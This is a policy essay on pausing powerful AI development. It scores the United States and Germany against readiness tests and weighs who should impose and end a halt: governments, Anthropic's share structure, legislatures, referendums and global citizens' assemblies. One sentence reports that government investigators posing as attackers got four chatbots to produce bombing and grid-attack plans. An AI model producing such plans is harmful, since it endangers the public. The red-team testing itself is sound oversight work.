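A demanding test might amount to a permanent ban. With a pass mark of 65 on the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, nine of the 135 countries would pass. If each country also had to score at least 65 on all five of the index's dimensions, before any penalty for misuse, only Norway, Italy, Ireland, France and the Netherlands would pass. With a pass mark of 80, no country would pass.

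*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) sets a standard that nobody meets. It scores 31 countries and other jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI becomes sentient. The United Kingdom did best, with 49 out of 100, and none was rated above "Partially Prepared". The whole world may be unprepared, or the standard may be too high, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

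People who design a readiness test should try it on past and present governments before they set the pass mark. They might conclude that powerful AI needs better institutions than any country has ever had. That position is coherent, but its supporters would be proposing a wait with no known end, and they should tell the public so.

### Testing the United States and Germany

Trying the test on two countries shows how much the result depends on the tester's choices. Suppose the tester measures general accountability with V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index and sets the pass mark at 0.65. At the end of 2025 Germany scored 0.78 and the United States 0.57, so Germany would pass and the United States would fail.

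This result depends on three judgements: that 0.65 is a reasonable mark on V-Dem's scale; that the index adequately covers authorisation, contestation and removal; and that the tester can leave out responsiveness because no good measure of it covers both countries. Leaving it out could hide a serious failing in either country.

The choice of index matters more here than random error. The top of V-Dem's likely range for the United States is 0.62, still below the pass mark of 0.65. But V-Dem calculates the American score from two other indices, one of elections (0.74) and one of checks and civil liberties (0.75). A tester who applied the weakest-link rule to those two would pass the United States.

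The combined index seems the better guide, because weak elections and weak checks make each other worse. Voters need courts and legislators to expose what a government has done, and courts need voters who will punish a government for ignoring them. Other evidence also suggests caution. *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026) describes a global report that found American democratic performance at its lowest in 50 years of measurement. *Poll* (Talev, 2026) reports that only 28% of Americans expect politicians who ignore the rule of law to face consequences. But neither finding sets a pass mark, and a reasonable tester could still disagree.

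No index measures the five AI capacities directly, so the scores in the next table are judgements. A capacity gets 0.2 if it is mostly missing, 0.5 if it is partly in place, and 0.8 if it is in place and there is good evidence that it works.

| Capacity | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to stop a developer | 0.2: bills to require checks before release are only proposals | 0.5: the European Commission can order a model off the EU market but cannot stop its training abroad |
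| Technical staff | 0.5: the federal testing centre has experts but only about $10 million a year | 0.5: Germany can draw on EU specialists, but this score is largely a guess |
| Access to company systems | 0.2: companies choose whether to take part in federal tests | 0.5: the Commission can demand access to models on the EU market, but not to those that companies use only in-house elsewhere |
| Courts that can review state uses of AI | 0.5: courts can rule against the government, but many people cannot afford to sue | 0.8: in 2023 the constitutional court struck down two states' rules on automated police data analysis |
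| Protection against capture | 0.2: the president can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies | 0.5: EU law protects some regulators, but in 2023 Germany opposed binding EU rules for the models that local companies were building |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Weakest link | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Germany and the United States both fail the test, whether it uses the average score or the lowest score. Many of the individual scores are debatable, but changing any one of them would not change the result. To pass under the lowest-score rule, Germany would have to move up one step on four capacities, and the United States would have to improve on all five.

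Germany scored 69 on the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, so it would have passed a test that used that index with a pass mark of 65. But part of its score reflects work on subjects such as AI literacy and gender equality, which is worthwhile but would not help anyone stop a developer.

The United States has the lower scores but could raise some of them faster. A single act of Congress could let inspectors into companies and allow an agency to halt training, and it would apply to most frontier developers. Germany could not impose such a law on developers in California, even with the support of the rest of the EU. If Germany passed the test, that would be a reason to trust it with its own powerful AI, but Germans would still be exposed to AI from countries that had failed.

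### Looking at what institutions did under pressure

Indices mostly describe institutions in ordinary times. A tester can supplement them with stress tests, which measure how institutions behaved when doing their job was difficult or expensive. For example, the tester could check whether a regulator has ever stopped a powerful firm.

Italy's data protection authority did so in spring 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT for about a month until OpenAI made changes. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 and kept it out of passenger service for 20 months. This showed that the agency has real power over one of the country's most important manufacturers, but it acted only after two crashes had killed 346 people and many other countries had grounded the plane. A regulator of powerful AI may be too late if it waits for a second disaster.

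China would pass the simplest version of this stress test because of what it did to Ant Group, so the tester also has to check whether the firm could appeal to an independent court and whether the regulators would have been punished for abusing their power. The tester can ask similar questions about other institutions, such as whether a court has stopped the government from using a system it badly wanted, or whether an official has published an embarrassing finding and kept the job.

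Regulators have rarely stopped large companies, and a lack of past cases is hard to interpret. If a regulator has never stopped one, it may have been too timid, or companies may have obeyed the rules because they knew it would act. Drills could provide fresher evidence. For example, an agency might order a developer, without warning, to pause a training run for two days while inspectors check whether the computers have really stopped. Such a short pause would do little harm, and we would learn a lot from a refusal.

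A successful drill would not show what a government would do when more is at stake, as the World Bank learned in Chad after oil money began to arrive. Inspectors should therefore repeat the drills after AI has become a major source of tax revenue and military strength, when a government has the most to lose by ordering a developer to stop.

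## Deciding who imposes the wait and who ends it

A drill can show whether a government is able to stop a developer, but someone still has to give the real order and later withdraw it. The institutions-first claim assumes that governments are unfit to oversee powerful AI, yet those governments would have to impose the halt, enforce it and decide when it ends. The circularity objection is that officials who would misuse the power to approve AI might also misuse the power to forbid it.

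The best reply is that stopping an activity demands less of a government than managing it well. Officials who manage AI have to judge a long series of tests, licences and safety plans, and companies can lobby over each decision. Stopping the construction of large data centres requires one rule and some inspectors to check electricity use.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively proposes American rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group thinks the government could already make companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation". A reader objected on the group's blog that no law allows this. Congress could authorize it with one statute.

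Two arms treaties show that the reply works when other countries can detect violations. In 1963 the Soviet Union, whose people could not remove their rulers, agreed with the United States and Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. It kept the agreement, and other countries could have detected the fallout if it had not. In 1972 it signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then ran an enormous programme to make them, which it could keep secret because outsiders could not see into its laboratories.

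Satellites can see data centre sites, so a halt on building them is more like the nuclear case. A halt on training is more like the biological one, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is running a medical service or training a forbidden model. Elected governments also keep secrets. The US National Security Agency, for example, collected records of millions of Americans' phone calls for years before a leak revealed the programme in 2013.

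Selective enforcement is also a danger. Kornbluh writes that the US Commerce Department went a year without acting on the Megaspeed case, which concerns alleged chip smuggling. If a president enforced a halt against every company except a friend's, the friend's company would have exclusive access to the best AI, which would be worse than having no halt.

An unreformed government can probably enforce a ban if outsiders can see violations and sue over them. Outside monitoring and lawsuits help much less in deciding when to end the ban, because someone has to judge whether institutions have improved, and the government has a stake in the answer.

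### Companies

Companies could impose a wait on themselves without any law, and Amodei's pacing plan began with a voluntary promise to let evaluators work inside Anthropic. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company could revise any part that got in its way. Karpf points out that the bank supervisors Amodei takes as his model work inside banks only because the government requires it.

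Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He keeps seeing ads for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for those jobs, while those on similar pay would depend on funders with a stake in the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's misleading accounts.

METR's assessment shows that outside evaluators can publish results that are uncomfortable for Anthropic, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. Amodei has since turned his plan into an outline for legislation. This answers part of Karpf's criticism, but a company still shouldn't design the rules it has to follow.

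Anthropic has also tried to restrain itself through its ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes who controls it:

- Public investors hold Class A shares, with one vote each.
- The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a joint company. It carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds a Class T share. The trust uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board.

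*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders generally cannot affect any result, "regardless of how they vote". If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes divide in the same way as the public's. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the joint company.

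The trust's members should not profit from going ahead, which is a reason to rely on their judgment. But only four of the five seats are filled, and the public did not choose those members and cannot remove them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a goal rather than for particular people. Members of the public therefore cannot sue as beneficiaries if the trustees neglect that goal.

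The trust's power is not secure either. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also finds that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. A company in that position should not decide when the wait ends, because it has too much to lose from a long one.

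### Legislatures and regulators

Because voters elect them, legislators have a much better claim to decide than a company has. Leaving the decision to them still carries the risks of capture and changes of government. A four-year reform would span a presidential election and two congressional ones, and a new majority could repeal the halt after any of them. A halt by presidential order could be even shorter, since the next president can cancel it without Congress, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI.

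Congress could give the decision to an expert agency instead. Kornbluh wants one with its own funding, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its budget from the Federal Reserve. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to ask for the next payment. If the president can dismiss the head of an AI agency, the agency will probably declare the country ready when the president wants it to.

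Kornbluh's proposal to let citizens and state attorneys general enforce the rules is more promising, because they could go to court when the agency did nothing. But they could do little about a secret project, because they would not know it existed.

### Referendums

A referendum would take the final decision away from politicians, but somebody would still have to write the question. In the polls that Hendrix compared, concern about the pace of AI varied a lot with the wording. If a halt needed 60% support, the wording could decide the result.

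In 2024, the Irish government changed a citizens' assembly's proposal on care before putting it to voters. The assembly had wanted the constitution to require the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care. The government's version promised only that the state would "strive" to support it. Some campaigners thought this was too weak, and 74% of voters rejected it. Nobody knows whether voters would have approved the assembly's version.

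About 44% of Irish voters took part. At that turnout, a 51% majority represents only 22% of the electorate. A minimum turnout can make things worse, though, because the smaller side can win by not voting. Suppose 45% of the electorate wants to lift a halt and 30% wants to keep it. If they all vote, turnout is 75% and the halt ends. If those who want to keep the halt stay at home, turnout is 45%, so a 50% minimum would keep it in place.

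The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, and a binding one would probably need a constitutional amendment. A U.S. referendum would also exclude about 96% of the world's people, and AI could influence the campaign. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) describes advocacy groups that already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters.

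### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

Members of a citizens' assembly have time to study a question before they answer it. Landemore and Tang propose an independent global assembly to serve as a witness for rival countries, and its members would have time to study the pace of AI before judging it.

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) describes an earlier version of this proposal. The United Nations would commission the process, but separate groups, including leaders in AI and in participatory democracy, would design and run it. Former members of citizens' assemblies would help govern it. The global assembly would agree on limits for AI and a universal bill of rights, and local assemblies would turn these into policies.

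Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, worries that there may not be time for all this and proposes three stages:

1. AI companies ask hundreds of millions of their users what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months, and the draft shows where regions disagree.
2. People discuss and correct the draft in live online meetings, with AI facilitators.
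3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly, which can approve, amend or replace the draft.

A lottery would select the global assembly's members. Landemore and colleagues cite a 2021 pilot assembly on climate change as a precedent. Its organisers chose 100 places around the world, with more in densely populated areas, then recruited candidates in each place and drew the members by lot. A 100-member assembly on AI that reflected the world's population would have about four Americans and 17 or 18 members each from India and China. Chinese members might fear punishment for criticising their government, and Americans might reject a decision in which they had so few votes.

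The assembly's evidence would include the results of the first two stages, and members could question experts, as they do in most citizens' assemblies. Members would also need reports from the evaluators inside the companies to judge whether those companies were keeping to an agreed pace. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that random selection protects an assembly from capture. Random selection makes members hard to bribe in advance, but companies could still lobby whoever chooses the experts.

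The first stage is hard to call independent, because AI companies' models would summarise what the public wants from those companies. Landemore recognises the problem and cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that the values expressed by 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of average people in 88 countries. She suggests that several models could debate the draft and leave a record of their disagreements, but admits that a few companies would still control all of them.

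The assembly could not order anyone to stop. Landemore expects its conclusions to bind governments only in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments that violate it can lose standing. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. However, governments and companies control the research and the chips, so they would have to impose those penalties. The assembly could help countries trust each other enough to wait if each would wait as long as the others did (a stag hunt), but it could do little about a country that preferred to race.

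Nobody has yet convened such an assembly on AI. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a global assembly that organisers were setting up, but its first subject was climate change.

### When governments could ignore the answer

National assemblies have a mixed record. Irish assemblies recommended marriage equality and a more liberal abortion law, and voters approved both in referendums, with 62% in 2015 and 66% in 2018. But the convention that backed marriage equality also recommended lowering the voting age to 16. The government promised a referendum on that but never held one.

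In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter". The convention made 149 proposals, and the government rejected some and weakened others. Members later gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their work into account.

The Canadian province of British Columbia made a firmer commitment. In 2004 it asked 160 citizens to choose a voting system and promised a referendum on their choice. The next year 57.7% of voters supported the proposed system, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed.

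Assemblies would probably be less influential on AI than these cases suggest, because governments tend to convene them on questions they are willing to hand over. A government could make a recommendation harder to ignore by promising, before the assembly meets, to put it to a vote in the assembly's own words and with a threshold already fixed.

Even then, an assembly's members go home once they have reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should pay less attention to lotteries and deliberation and more to lasting publics. For a halt on AI, that would mean relying on parties, unions and campaign groups to keep pressure on the government after the assembly had finished.

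### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that wider public participation is the wrong goal. He thinks AI does not need this extra source of legitimacy and that participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions. He adds that participation takes a lot of time and money, which can create new injustices, and that a popular process can overlook moral problems. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies that carry out public decisions.

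This is a good argument against consulting the public about the design of every chatbot. It is much weaker against a public decision on AI that could replace soldiers and officials, because that decision affects whether people can later remove their government. The duplication complaint also assumes that existing institutions work, which the institutions-first side disputes. Himmelreich's remedy is still close to what that side wants, though both could agree on better agencies and disagree about whether AI should wait for them.

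### What happens if nobody decides

The law has to specify what happens if the judge, whoever it is, makes no decision. An open-ended halt would then continue, which suits opponents of AI who want reform to fail. It could also suit a leading AI company, because a halt on training would protect its best model from newer competitors.

If a halt expires on a set date, companies can lobby against reform and wait for that date. Suppose a halt lasts two years at a time and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing. A reform that takes four years needs one renewal, but one that takes twenty years needs nine, and the chance that all nine pass is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

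If permission to develop AI expires instead, companies need reform to succeed so they can continue, and they have to help it along. Kornbluh points to a similar rule for hazardous waste. In 1984 Congress banned companies from burying untreated waste after certain dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards. The agency largely met its deadlines, probably in part because companies that needed to dispose of waste wanted the standards too. AI companies would have a similar incentive to support reform, though they would also lobby for the weakest version that would let them continue.

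An automatic rule still needs someone to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business by January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but President Trump repeatedly told officials not to enforce it. A president could also decline to enforce the expiry of AI companies' permissions, especially if the economy had come to depend on those companies.

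### A combined design

A country could reduce these problems by dividing the work between several bodies:

| Body | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Sets the readiness test and pass mark in advance, and votes on each renewal | Change the pass mark just before a vote |
| Measuring body | Applies the test with two separate teams and publishes the results | Decide whether to lift the halt |
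| Citizens' assembly | Questions both teams and recommends a decision before each vote | Change the scores |
| Courts | Hear cases from citizens and states against companies and the government | Decide whether the country is ready |

The measuring body should be beyond the president's control. In the United States, Congress could place it in the legislative branch alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. That office already does some testing of this kind. Kornbluh reports that its investigators posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid.

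The assembly could also set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly in an emergency, then review whether the officials stayed within them. *What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide* recommends assemblies for both tasks.

The halt would last two years at a time. If the country failed the readiness test, the halt would continue unless three-fifths of legislators voted to end it. If the country passed, a simple majority could replace the halt with a two-year permission, which would lapse unless the country passed again and the legislature renewed it. After eight years, the halt would end unless a majority voted to keep it. Opponents of AI could delay reform, but they could not keep the halt going forever by doing nothing. Companies could wait out the eight years, but helping with reform might cost them less.

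This schedule is too slow for a country that halts training on its own with a lead of a few months. It would suit a halt that rivals had also agreed to, or a domestic ban on automated police. It also gives no vote to people in other countries, and the courts could not stop a project that remained secret.

In the United States, a later Congress could also repeal the whole arrangement, including the three-fifths rule, unless it was part of the Constitution. Congress and the president would first have to approve these safeguards, which are meant to restrain them.
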